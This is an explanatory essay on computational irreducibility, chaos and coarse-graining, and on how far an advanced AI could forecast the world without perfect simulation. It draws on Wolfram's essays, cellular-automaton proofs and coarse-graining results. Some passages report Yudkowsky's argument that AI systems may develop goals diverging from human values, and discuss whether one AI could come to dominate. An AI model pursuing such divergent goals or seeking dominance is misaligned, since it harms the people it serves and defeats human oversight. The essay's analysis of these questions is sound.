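# Computational irreducibility and how far advanced AI could predict the world without simulating it perfectly

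## The claim, the objection and the questions that decide between them

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its exact outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software designer, named the idea in the 1980s, but the question behind it is older. In his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and could do the calculations. Nothing would be uncertain to it, in the future or the past. Laplace thought people would always know far less than this, and he regarded probability as the tool for reasoning with such limited knowledge.

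Exact prediction of the kind Laplace imagined raises two doubts. First, if working out the world's future takes as many steps as the world takes to get there, a predictor inside the world cannot run ahead of it. Second, no measurement is exact, and in some systems a tiny error at the start soon grows large enough to make the forecast useless. Both doubts apply to machines as much as to people. Some people conclude that even a very capable AI could foresee and steer little of what happens. Others reply that forecasters and engineers have achieved a good deal without exact prediction.

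### Six terms

A simulation computes a system's later states by applying a model of its rules step by step. For example, a spreadsheet can simulate a mortgage by adding the interest and subtracting the payment each month. But a formula can also give the debt after any number of months directly. With an opening debt D, a monthly interest rate r and a fixed payment P, the debt after n months is D(1 + r)^n − P((1 + r)^n − 1)/r, so you can calculate the debt at month 200 without working through the 199 months before it. An irreducible process has no such formula or any other shortcut that saves much work.

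Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with one that keeps fewer variables. A traffic report that gives the average speed on a stretch of motorway leaves out the individual cars, but a driver can still use it to plan. A learned surrogate is a neural network trained on simulated or observed data to give a simulator's output with much less computation. Similarly, a baker can judge from the colour of the crust when a loaf is done without solving an equation for heat flow in dough.

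Chaos is deterministic behaviour in which small errors in the starting state grow exponentially. On a pinball table, two shots that leave the plunger almost identically follow very different paths after a few bumpers. The prediction horizon is the lead time beyond which a forecast is no better than long-run averages. A rain forecast for tomorrow is useful, but one for a particular afternoon three months away adds nothing to what people already know about that month. Skill is how much better a forecast is than a simple baseline such as the seasonal average. Someone who predicts every July morning that Seville will be hot is nearly always right but has no skill, because the seasonal average gives the same forecast.

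### The argument that perfect simulation is unnecessary

In premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Goals usually depend on a few coarse quantities.
2. A forecaster can often predict those quantities without tracking every detail.
3. Where prediction fails, correction along the way or a different plan can stand in for it.
4. So the lack of a perfect simulation does not by itself bound an AI's power.

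The conclusion removes only one reason for thinking that an AI's power has a low ceiling. An AI might still be limited by a lack of money, equipment, time or cooperation from the people it needs.

The first premise includes the word "usually" because some goals depend on exact details that an average leaves out. A bridge builder needs to know whether the deck will hold, not how each atom of steel moves. But someone who wants to open an encrypted file needs the whole key, because a key with one wrong digit won't work.

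The second premise can fail even when the goal is coarse. The winner of an election is a very coarse fact, but a few hundred votes can decide a close race.

As for the third, a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast. This works because the room cools slowly and the heater is strong enough. Correction also requires that the error is measured in time and can still be undone. A host who cannot tell whether it will rain can book a hall instead of a lawn, but the hall costs money.

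### Four obstacles in the objection

People often state the objection as a single claim that the world is too complex to predict. The blogger Pollack gives a typical version in *Stephen Wolfram On AI And Irreducible Complexity*, his account of a conversation between Wolfram and the physicist Brian Greene. He says nobody can predict weather or turbulent flow, both chaotic, faster than by letting them run, and he reports Wolfram's view that even a superintelligence is subject to this limit. This version treats chaos and computational irreducibility as the same obstacle. They are two of at least four obstacles to prediction, which need different remedies.

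The first is the absence of a shortcut, which can occur even when the data are known exactly. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change step by step under one fixed local rule. A programmer can know its starting row exactly and still have no way to learn row one million except by computing the rows in between. A computer that runs the same rules faster than the original system will still finish first, because irreducibility concerns the number of steps and not how long each one takes.

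Growing error is a separate problem from irreducibility, and it can occur even where a shortcut exists. One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. In binary, each step just deletes the first digit after the point, so anyone can jump to step one thousand by deleting a thousand digits. But any error in the starting number doubles at every step. Extending a useful forecast by ten steps therefore requires measuring the starting number about a thousand times more precisely, and a faster computer doesn't help with that.

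Missing data can also prevent accurate prediction, even in a simple and stable system. A stranger's bank balance follows ordinary arithmetic, but no amount of reasoning will reveal it to someone who has seen neither the account nor any evidence of what the stranger earns and spends. Better inference can extract more information from such evidence, but only if some exists.

Finally, people respond to predictions, so a forecast can change the outcome it describes. If a radio station announces a jam on the ring road, drivers take the side streets and the jam moves there. A forecaster can avoid this by keeping her prediction private, but only until she acts on it and others notice.

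An objector who keeps these obstacles apart can make a strong case while accepting that bridges stand and that tomorrow's weather forecast is useful. He claims that ambitious goals, such as running an economy or winning a war, face all four obstacles at once: the outcome depends on millions of private intentions that nobody has recorded, small differences grow, the other side reacts, and by the time a mistake is visible it may be too late to correct. If he is right, premises 2 and 3 fail for the very goals that would make an AI powerful. This objection is serious, but it is about particular systems, so no general theorem about computation will establish it.

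### Wolfram's essay of 2023

*Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (Wolfram, 2023) gives the most developed version of the irreducibility view as it applies to AI. It starts from Wolfram's observation in the 1980s that very small programs, which just apply simple rules repeatedly, can generate great complexity. He adds what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple are equivalent in the kinds of computation they can do. A brain or a computer that tries to predict what such a system will do without following each step therefore has no advantage in sophistication over it, and in general has to go through the same computation. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram writes that a predictor would have to be "infinitely smarter" than the system to avoid this. He had also said in 2016, in *Stephen Wolfram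 Q&A*, that the principle makes the idea of superintelligence less plausible.

The principle is an unproved hypothesis of Wolfram's. Even if it is true, it only weakly supports that last step, because it concerns what a system could compute given unlimited time and memory. A home computer from 1990 and a modern data centre are equivalent in that sense, but nobody would expect them to forecast storms equally well. Which of two predictors does better usually depends on their speed, memory and data, which the principle does not cover.

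Wolfram also concedes most of what premise 2 requires. He holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that someone can predict even though the whole system is unpredictable. He gives the small example of a pattern whose leftmost cell is always black, and he ties scientific and technological progress to the discovery of such pockets. But there is no assurance that a pocket contains the quantity somebody wants to know. Wolfram raises that doubt himself when he asks whether the predictable features will be interesting, and he answers that maybe some of them will be.

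He does challenge the argument on how long people can keep operating at one level of abstraction. Eventually, he says, they will run into things that force them below it. He thinks an automated world arranged for comfort will not stay that way, because societies are computationally irreducible as well as nature. He gives the example of computer security, where connecting people and machines in a seamless network creates a new kind of trouble that the network's automation did not cover. This seems right, but "eventually" doesn't specify how often such surprises occur. Surprises every fifty years and surprises every five minutes would both fit the claim, but they would affect planning very differently.

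His advice for living with unpredictable AIs is, in effect, premise 3. He compares them to the weather, expects some AI equivalent of a hurricane or an ice age, and recommends building civilisation so that such events do not fundamentally matter to it. He also says that much of the predictability of modern life comes from how people have built and controlled their surroundings. That kind of control substitutes for foresight, and he does not explain in the essay why an AI could not use it too.

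In the afterword, Wolfram examines US census records of occupations since 1850 and finds that agriculture fell from just over half of all jobs to a few percent, while construction kept roughly the same share for a century and a half. Large changes in the number of jobs in a category generally took decades, and most of the few sharp changes coincided with specific economic events. In time-use surveys, the average hours of people in paid work hardly changed in half a century. These coarse measures of society changed slowly, even though nobody could have foreseen the individual careers that make them up. But a pattern found in hindsight is not a forecast made in advance. Someone in 1850 who expected every share to persist would have been roughly right about construction and very wrong about agriculture.

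Wolfram also writes that irreducibility comes "to the rescue" against the prospect of a single apex intelligence that dominates everything else. He argues that no computational system can be best at everything, because for any achievement one specifies, some other possible program exceeds it. But that program need only exist among all possible programs, and perhaps nobody has built it. An AI also would not have to be best at everything to dominate; it would have to be sufficiently better than the people and machines actually around it. Wolfram expects an "ecosystem" of many AIs as the final outcome, but he allows that this might not happen in the shorter term, and he sees some danger in the present centralisation.

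Much of the essay concerns the reverse problem, people trying to foresee what AIs will do. Wolfram thinks it impossible to prove that an AI will never do anything "crazy", for any realistic definition of the word. The post *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment* quotes him as saying of systems of rules for AIs, "There will always be an unexpected consequence." Irreducibility is more damaging to this kind of guarantee than to ordinary forecasts, because a single exception refutes a "never", while a method that works nine times in ten is often good enough for someone steering towards a goal.

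### The discussion with Yudkowsky

In November 2024 Wolfram discussed AI risk on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading advocate of the view that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. According to the podcast's summary of the episode, *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence mainly because alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people want) is hard and because these systems may develop goals that diverge from human values. Wolfram acknowledged potential risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears.

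So the main disagreement was about goals, and prediction was a side issue. MLST's list of topics shows about thirteen minutes near the start on irreducibility and the limits of intelligence. The item closest to this question, on irreducibility and probabilistic prediction, takes up less than four minutes. *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a listener's account, describes Wolfram's remarks on irreducibility as scattered throughout the discussion. According to the same account, Wolfram said he had long been used to computers smarter than he is and regards the universe itself as smarter than he is.

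That last remark fits the essay's comparison of AIs with the weather, and it has the same weakness. Unlike a storm that misses a town, a competent system with a goal tries again when it fails, which makes its results easier to predict than its actions. A club player facing a grandmaster cannot predict the moves but can be nearly certain who will win. Yudkowsky's position needs only that second kind of forecast. He objects to the phrase "AI risk" because nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth (MIRI, 2025). The comparison is a coarse forecast of the outcome, not of the path to it. For an asteroid, a well-tested law and a few measurements justify the forecast. Whether anything comparable justifies Yudkowsky's is a dispute about the goals of AI systems, which irreducibility will not settle in either man's favour.

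### The questions

"An AI could not predict the economy" can mean many different things. Answering six questions makes the claim specific enough for evidence to count for or against it.

1. Which quantity? Next year's unemployment rate and the names of the people who will lose their jobs both belong to the economy, and only the first is coarse.
2. How accurately? A finance ministry may need the rate to within half a percentage point. A speculator may need only to be right slightly more often than the market price implies.
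3. How far ahead? A method can be excellent at three months and useless at three years.
4. From what data? Published statistics arrive weeks late, while a company that processes card payments sees spending the same day.
5. Compared with whose forecast? Measured against Laplace's intelligence, every forecaster fails. Measured against a rival who has to act on the same day, a small advantage in skill may be enough.
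6. With what chance to correct? A central bank that has misjudged the interest rate can change it at the next meeting. A government that has started a war on a bad forecast has no such meeting to wait for.

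## Checking whether irreducibility rules out the forecast

The claim that a system is irreducible is mathematical, so it can be true, false or unproved. Researchers have studied irreducibility mostly in elementary cellular automata, which are about the simplest systems that change over time. Each is a row of cells coloured black (1) or white (0), and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can show eight patterns, and a rule assigns a result to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. A rule's number is its list of eight results read in binary. For the patterns 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001 and 000, rule 30 gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and 00011110 is 30 in binary. Programmers usually print each new row below the last, which turns the history into a picture.

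Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by how these pictures look. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) gives an example of each. Under rule 250 the row becomes uniform (class 1), and under rule 108 it falls into a simple cycle (class 2). Rule 90 produces patterns that look random (class 3), and rule 110 mixes randomness with regular structures (class 4). Anyone can predict a uniform row or a cycle without simulating it, so the dispute is about classes 3 and 4.

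### Wolfram's claim and its basis

Wolfram (1985) originally argued, in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, that a shortcut requires the predictor's computations to be more sophisticated than those of the system it predicts. A universal system can, with a suitable starting state, carry out any computation that any computer can. No predictor can be more sophisticated than that, so a universal system has no general shortcut. Wolfram suggested that such systems are common in nature and that reducibility "may well be the exception rather than the rule".

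In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram calls a system irreducible if predicting it takes "almost as many steps of computation" as the system itself takes. He thinks irreducibility is common because of the Principle of Computational Equivalence. As the book words it, the principle implies that almost any system that is not obviously simple is universal, even from typical simple starting states. If that is right, irreducibility is nearly everywhere, and Wolfram concludes that there can be "no easy theory" for almost any behaviour that seems complex to us.

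Wolfram is more careful about what was known in his 1985 paper. He writes that class 4 automata are "strongly suspected" to be universal, and that he expects most class 3 automata to be irreducible even if they are not universal. He lists a few physical systems from which someone could build a universal computer, such as electric circuits, networks of chemical reactions, and gases of hard spheres with obstacles in their way. He concedes that these constructions are arcane and that hard problems would be rare if they occurred nowhere else. He thinks hard problems are common because scientists know few shortcuts for many systems and study them only by simulation. That is some evidence, but a shortcut can be hard to see even when it exists.

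### Rule 90 has a shortcut, and nobody has found one for rule 30

Started from a random row, rule 90 produces a picture in which most people would see no order at all. The rule itself is an exclusive or, written ⊕, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If x_t(i) is the colour of cell i after t steps, then

x_{t+1}(i) = x_t(i − 1) ⊕ x_t(i + 1).

Applying this twice gives four terms, x_t(i − 2) ⊕ x_t(i) ⊕ x_t(i) ⊕ x_t(i + 2). The two middle terms are the same and cancel, so two steps of the rule amount to one exclusive or of the cells two places away on either side. The same cancellation works again for four steps, for eight, and for every power of two:

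x_{t+2^k}(i) = x_t(i − 2^k) ⊕ x_t(i + 2^k).

You can therefore jump 2^k steps by copying the row, shifting one copy 2^k cells to the left and the other 2^k cells to the right, and combining them. One million is the sum of seven powers of two (524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64), so seven jumps replace a million steps. If the first row has a single black cell, each jump doubles the number of black cells, so row one million has exactly 128, and you could work out their positions by hand.

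The physicist Hervé Zwirn and the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) that simulating n rows from a single black cell takes about n² cell updates, because the pattern widens as it grows. For a million rows, that is about a trillion updates. For rule 90, the direct method needs a number of operations proportional only to n, and most of those go into writing out the row. Computing just one cell takes even fewer. Wolfram describes a procedure for such nested patterns that works on the binary digits of the cell's position, and it finds a cell a million rows down in 20 steps, one per digit.

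Rule 30 differs from rule 90 by very little:

x_{t+1}(i) = x_t(i − 1) ⊕ (x_t(i) ∨ x_t(i + 1)),

where ∨ is an ordinary "or". That "or" is enough to spoil the trick. Under rule 90 the patterns that grow from two separate black cells just overlay each other, whereas under rule 30 they interact. The formula for two steps is longer than the formula for one, nothing convenient cancels, and it keeps growing. According to Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, no shortcut is known that gives the colour of every cell in rule 30's pattern.

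Mathematicians can say little more than that no shortcut is known for rule 30, and even much weaker statements about it are hard to prove. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that no cell keeps the same colour for ever if the starting row contains finitely many black cells. The paper describes ruling out longer repeating cycles as the natural next step. Even that would fall far short of proving irreducibility, because it would rule out only behaviour that is trivially easy to forecast.

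The two rules show that a system's appearance doesn't reveal whether it is irreducible. Rule 90 is Tabatabaei Ghomi's own example of class 3, yet it has an enormous shortcut. Someone who had seen only the pictures would have called both rules irreducible and been wrong about Rule 90.

### What is proved about rule 110

The firmest results concern rule 110, which Matthew Cook proved in 2004 to be universal, meaning that it can run any computer program. You write the program and its data into the starting row in a special code, let the rule run, and read the answer from the pattern. So no single method can answer every question about rule 110's unlimited future. We could use such a method to determine which programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can do that for all programs.

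A forecast normally has a deadline, though, and Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting rule 110 a given number of steps ahead is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Finding the colour of a cell after t steps is in P because plain simulation takes about t² updates. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. For rule 90, the jumps allow many processors to share the prediction and finish in a number of rounds that grows only like a power of log t. If someone found a way to do this for rule 110, every problem in P could be sped up similarly. Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

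This is strong evidence that rule 110 has no shortcut like that of rule 90. But it covers the full range of starting rows, including those carefully coded as programs, so forecasting from a single black cell could still be easy. It also doesn't rule out a moderate speedup, such as a method that takes t^1.5 operations where simulation takes t². For t equal to one million, that method would take a thousandth as many operations.

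Some computations provably have no large shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye derive this from a standard theorem, which shows that certain tasks can be done in about n² log² n steps but not in n². If a universal machine could run all its programs faster by a factor of more than about log² n, it could do those tasks in n² steps, which the theorem rules out. We don't yet know which particular systems lack a large shortcut.

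### A definition that allows proofs

Wolfram's phrase "almost as many steps" is too vague to prove anything about, so Zwirn and Delahaye set out to replace it. They wanted to capture the ideas that no method is faster than simulation and that every method has to go through roughly the same intermediate stages.

Let E_n be the row after n steps. Call a program a simulator if, when given n, it writes down E_1, E_2 and so on in order until it reaches E_n. Let T(n) be the number of steps that the fastest simulator takes, ignoring constant factors. A program M approximates a simulator if it passes in order through intermediate results r_1, r_2, …, r_n, and one fixed program P can turn each r_i into E_i in F(i) steps, where

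F(n) = o(T(n)/n).

The notation means that F(n) divided by T(n)/n shrinks towards zero as n grows. T(n)/n is the average work per step of the simulation, so a program that has computed r_i has done almost all the work of reaching row i. An automaton is computationally irreducible if and only if every program that computes E_n for all n approximates a simulator.

From this they prove that if the automaton is irreducible, then for every program M that computes all the rows in time T_M(n), there is a constant c such that T(n) ≤ c · T_M(n) for all large n. The proof turns M into a simulator by interrupting it at each r_i to run P and write down E_i. The interruptions add only a negligible amount of time, so if M were much faster than T(n), the new simulator would be faster than the fastest simulator, which is a contradiction.

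*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) later loosened the condition on F. If automata like rule 30 are irreducible, T(n)/n is only about n, and P needs about n steps just to write out the row. The paper also distinguished strongly irreducible functions, which are irreducible at every n, from functions that are irreducible at infinitely many n. Inserting a 1 between each of the values of a strongly irreducible function gives a function that is still irreducible in the weaker sense, even though half of its values are known to be 1 without running the computation. So a proof of irreducibility in the weaker sense would not show that a particular value is hard to compute.

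Neither paper proves that any explicit system is irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye list rule 30, rule 110 and the sequence of prime numbers as candidates and leave the proof as an open problem. Two years later Zwirn offered further candidates, again without proof. Anyone who states as fact that the weather or an economy is irreducible in this sense is therefore claiming more than these papers establish even for simple cellular automata such as rule 30.

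### How much unpredictability would follow

Tabatabaei Ghomi asks what would be impossible to predict if irreducibility were proved. He challenges the philosophers Mark Bedau and Philippe Huneman, who explain emergence (the appearance of large-scale behaviour that seems new given the parts) by saying that irreducibility makes some phenomena unpredictable for any observer except by simulation. He considers each possible meaning of "irreducible" and finds that none guarantees as much as their explanation requires.

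Irreducibility can mean that a system is subject to the halting problem, Turing's result that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Tabatabaei Ghomi considers this meaning the closest to what Wolfram wrote. Irreducibility in this sense rules out a single method that works for every system and every starting state. It still allows many methods that each work on a broad group of cases, and science has always relied on such methods.

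The mathematician Rudy Rucker seems to take irreducibility to mean that no formula gives the result directly. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that there can be a faster route to the result even without such a formula. The example is a colony in which every bacterium divides once per generation and none dies. Program A adds the new bacteria one at a time, which takes 2^n − 1 additions to reach generation n. Program B doubles the total n times. Even if nobody could write the answer as 2^n, program B would predict program A's result long before A finished.

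Zwirn and Delahaye's definition also excludes faster routes, but only as n grows without limit, so it doesn't rule out a faster route to a forecast for a particular date. Two programs' running times can grow at the same rate even though one program always takes a tenth as long as the other. A program whose running time grows much faster can even be quicker when n is small. In Tabatabaei Ghomi's example, program A is quicker than an inefficient version of program B until the tenth generation.

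Under other readings, irreducibility concerns only exact prediction. If it means that the problem is NP-hard, then no fast exact method is known, but a fast approximate one may still exist. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld have shown that merging neighbouring cells into blocks can turn some apparently irreducible cellular automata, including rule 110, into predictable ones.

Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility guarantees unpredictability only for all cases at once, over unlimited time, or at perfect precision. No real forecast meets any of those standards or is expected to. Forecasters grade their work on a scale, such as the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened. For a yes-or-no event, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. He imagines two forecasters who both correctly predict whether it will rain on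 six days out of ten. The one who always states 60 percent confidence scores 0.48, while the one who always states 90 percent scores 0.66. Someone who said fifty-fifty every day would score 0.5, so the first forecaster does slightly better than someone with no information, and the second does worse. Irreducibility has no bearing on what score a forecaster can get.

A defender of Wolfram can answer some of these objections. The halting problem concerns unlimited time, but Wolfram's first example in 1985 is the colour of a cell after a definite number of steps. He treats undecidability as one consequence of irreducibility, so the two can't be the same thing. Tabatabaei Ghomi also quotes the 2002 definition without the word "almost", which already allowed for small savings. Zenil and colleagues reject measures of how the computation required grows with the size of the input, because Wolfram's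 question still makes sense for one machine with one fixed start, where such measures don't apply. But for one fixed start and one fixed row, the fastest program prints a stored answer, as Zwirn and Delahaye observe, so this last reply leaves it unclear what "no shortcut" means.

The better reply is that Tabatabaei Ghomi shows only that an irreducible system might allow good approximate forecasts, not that a given system does. The centre cell of rule 30 at step one million, for example, is either black or white, so no forecast of it can be approximately right, and no published method short of simulation is known to predict it better than chance. Zwirn adds that rule 30, unlike rule 110, seems impossible to describe at a coarser scale. A defender can therefore still claim that a particular quantity in a particular system can't be usefully forecast without simulation, but can't infer this from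 irreducibility alone.

### Steps and seconds

A faster computer can still finish ahead of an irreducible process, as Zenil and colleagues allow in their statement of the principle. Suppose a shop sign displays rule 30 from a single black cell, one new row per second. It will reach row one million after eleven and a half days. A passer-by who knows the rule and the first row can simulate it on her own computer. An ordinary processor handles 64 cells at a time, so it finishes the trillion cell updates in about a minute, and she knows the millionth row more than eleven days before the sign shows it.

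She does need the rule and the starting row exactly. An error in one cell of the starting row moves one cell to the right at every step. She also can't gain much by packing steps together. Wolfram considers this and answers that a rule which executes several steps at once is itself more complicated. For elementary automata, a cell's value ten steps later depends on 21 cells, so a table of all the results has 2^21 entries, about two million. A table that size is practical and would reduce the number of rounds tenfold, but twenty steps need a table of more than two trillion entries. Packing steps together therefore speeds up the forecast only by a fixed factor, whereas the jumps of rule 90 get longer as the forecast does.

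Whether a computer can outrun an irreducible process therefore depends on how fast and how large the process is. A computer can easily outrun a sign, or any slow process with few parts and known rules, so it hardly matters whether a shortcut or a simpler description exists. A cubic centimetre of air, however, contains more than 10^19 molecules, each of which collides several billion times a second, so there are more than 10^28 collisions every second. Even at one operation per collision, a supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations a second would need over three hundred years to follow one second of this. A computer can therefore outrun the air only if there is a shortcut or a simpler description.

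### Neural networks and pockets of reducibility

A trained network might find a shortcut that people have missed. Wolfram tested this in 2024 in *Can AI Solve Science?*. He trained a network of 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide, from a cellular automaton that mixes simple and complicated regions. The network was given the top half of each picture and had to continue it. Wolfram found that it was basically right in simple regions and often vaguely right in complicated ones, where it missed the details. Once a prediction went slightly wrong, it got worse. More training helped, but the improvement seemed to level off. The error had sometimes dropped suddenly during training, though, and Wolfram says it might do so again.

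Wolfram got a similar result for the three-body problem, the motion of three masses under their mutual gravity. A simpler network did well on simple orbits but worse as the orbits became more complicated. He takes this failure as further evidence that the three-body problem is irreducible, and he thinks sensitivity to the starting positions is not the main cause.

This inference is weak, as his own essay shows. In an earlier test he trained small networks on part of a sine-like curve, the motion of a weight on a spring, and asked them to continue it. Neither these nor larger networks could do so. Yet a one-line formula gives that curve for all time, so the failure came from the networks and is not evidence that the curve is irreducible. The Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid in which each cell's fate depends on how many of its eight neighbours are alive, provides similar evidence.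 Computing one step is trivial, but according to *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026), Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon found in 2021 that standard networks could not reliably learn it unless they were much wider than the task requires. The 2026 paper claims that a different activation function, the formula each unit uses to turn its inputs into an output, makes the learning much easier. If changing that formula can make a network succeed, then a network's failure is poor evidence about whether the system it is trying to predict is reducible.

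A network that reliably gave row one million of rule 30, with much less work than simulation, would refute the conjecture for that rule in practice. Two newer experiments instead test whether networks can learn a rule. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) uses transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on five rules, including rule 30. The experimenters hid the correct results for some neighbourhood patterns throughout training, so the network could infer them only from the errors that wrong guesses caused in visible cells two or more steps later. The paper concludes that transformers can do this. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) trains a network called SEAD on single steps of rule 110, with the correct results supplied, and reports that it then simulates the rule precisely. A network that has learned rule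 30 still has to apply it a million times to reach row one million. But the ability to learn rules is useful to someone like the passer-by, who could outrun the sign only because she already knew its rule.

Wolfram suggests that networks can help people find more pockets of reducibility. He expects that networks that predict protein shapes have already found some that nobody knew about, but he doesn't know whether networks can find the rest. In 2002 he was less optimistic about such pockets and wrote that a great many systems are irreducible apart from perhaps a "small superficial amount" of reducibility. That is compatible with his later view that there are infinitely many pockets, since together they can still cover very little of a system.

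Parts of the Rule 30 pattern can be predicted without simulating it. Suppose the pattern starts from a single black cell, and the cells in each row are numbered from its left edge. The colour in each place depends only on the colours in the previous row, in that place and the two places before it. Because the first place is always black, working outwards from it shows that every place eventually settles into a repeating cycle. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) studies these cycles. From the second row after the start, the third place is always white, and the fourth is white in even-numbered rows and black in odd ones. So we know without simulation that row one million begins black, black, white, white. As Wolfram says, there are infinitely many places and each has its cycle. But the centre cell is one place further from the edge in each new row, so no single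 cycle gives its colours.

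## Finding a coarser description that can be predicted

Even if there is no shortcut to predicting a system's details, a forecaster may be able to predict its coarser behavior. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld tested how often this is possible in the 256 elementary cellular automata.

### Coarsening a cellular automaton

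Their procedure has four steps.

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells. With two colours, a block can have 2^N different contents.
2. Choose a projection P, a table that gives each of these contents a coarse symbol. Some contents have to share a symbol, because otherwise P would discard nothing.
3. Run the original rule for N steps on every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, and record what the middle block becomes. Three blocks are enough because influence travels only one cell per step.
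4. Check whether the coarse symbols of the three blocks always determine the coarse symbol of the result. If they do, they define a coarse rule. If they don't, try another P or another N.

Write f for one step of the original rule, g for one step of the coarse rule, and a for the starting row. The test in step 4 is then a closure condition:

P(f^N(a)) = g(P(a)) for every a.

Running the original rule f on a row a for N steps and then coarsening the result with P has to give the same row as coarsening a first and then applying the coarse rule g once. Applying this condition t times gives P(f^(Nt)(a)) = g^t(P(a)), so the coarse forecast stays exact however long it runs.

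Rule 90 shows how the test can fail. Two steps of rule 90 combine the cells two places away on either side, so with N = 2 each new block is the exclusive or of its left and right neighbours, cell by cell. Suppose P counts the black cells in a block, which is equivalent to taking the average, the obvious quantity to try. Neighbours 10 and 10 produce 00, while neighbours 10 and 01 produce 11. All these neighbours have a count of one, but the results have counts of zero and two, so no coarse rule exists. Now suppose P records only whether the count is odd or even, which few people would think to try. Zero and two are both even, every other combination also passes, and the coarse rule is rule 90 again.

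### Reducing rule 146 to rule 128 by hand

Rule 146, which is in class 3, gives 1 for the patterns 111, 100 and 001, and 0 for the other five. Rule 128 gives 1 only for 111. Israeli and Goldenfeld reduce rule 146 to rule 128 with N = 3 and a projection that turns a block into 1 if all three of its cells are 1, and into 0 otherwise.

Under rule 146, three adjacent cells can all be 1 after a step only if the five cells that determined them were all 1. If those five cells are a, b, c, d and e, then abc, bcd and cde must each be 111, 100 or 001, the only patterns that give 1. If abc is 100, then bcd starts with 00 and has to be 001. But then cde starts with 01, and no pattern that starts with 01 gives 1. If abc is 001, then bcd starts with 01 and fails for the same reason. So abc is 111, which forces bcd and then cde to be 111 too.

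Five adjacent 1s can therefore only come from seven in the row before, and seven only from nine. So a block of three 1s after three steps requires nine 1s at the start, which fill the block and its two neighbours. Nine are also enough, because a cell stays 1 when it and both its neighbours are 1. A coarse cell is thus 1 after one coarse step exactly when it and both its neighbours were 1, which is rule 128.

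You can predict rule 128 without simulating it, because a coarse cell is 1 after t coarse steps exactly when the 2t + 1 coarse cells centred on it were all 1 at the start. To learn whether a block under rule 146 will be all black after 999,999 steps, you only have to check whether the 2,000,001 cells centred on it in the first row are all black.

How useful this forecast is depends on the first row. A solid black stretch of 3,000 cells loses one cell at each end per step, so you know it will disappear after 1,500 steps, and no new stretch of three or more can form. But if each cell of the first row is black or white at random, only about one block in 512 is all black after three steps, and one in 32,768 after six. The forecast soon becomes "not all black" nearly everywhere, which is correct but leaves seven possible patterns for each block, and the cells go on changing in a way that looks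 random.

### The results for all 256 rules

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a reduction for 240 of the 256 rules, including some from each of Wolfram's four classes. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right exchanged, black and white exchanged, or both. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that these rules also have reductions and that they lacked the computing power to find them, but they don't know. Apparent complexity doesn't explain the failures, since rule 154 is in class 2, whose rules behave simply.

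For rule 110, which Cook proved universal, the result is weaker than the total of 240 suggests. Using blocks of seven cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could eliminate only 6 of the 128 symbols. Two years later, their *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* reported eliminating 1,131 of 4,096 symbols with blocks of twelve cells. These coarse automata are still as complex as rule 110 because of the kind of detail that the reductions discard.

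Israeli and Goldenfeld call a difference between two blocks irrelevant if it has no effect on later rows, whatever the neighbouring blocks contain. Merging two such blocks saves some memory, but the coarse automaton still has to reproduce everything the original does in the long run. A relevant difference does change later rows, but a projection can still discard it if none of its effects ever show up in the coarse symbols. For example, a shop that records only its daily takings can ignore whether customers pay in cash or by card, because this changes how much money is in the till all afternoon but not the takings.

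Rule 146 can be reduced by discarding either irrelevant or relevant detail. Using blocks of six cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld merged two pairs of blocks whose differences were irrelevant, which left an automaton with 62 colours. The reduction to rule 128 discards relevant detail. When they changed a small piece of the first row, the difference spread without limit in rule 146, but the coarse picture stayed exactly the same. Only reductions that discard relevant detail can turn a complex rule into a simple one.

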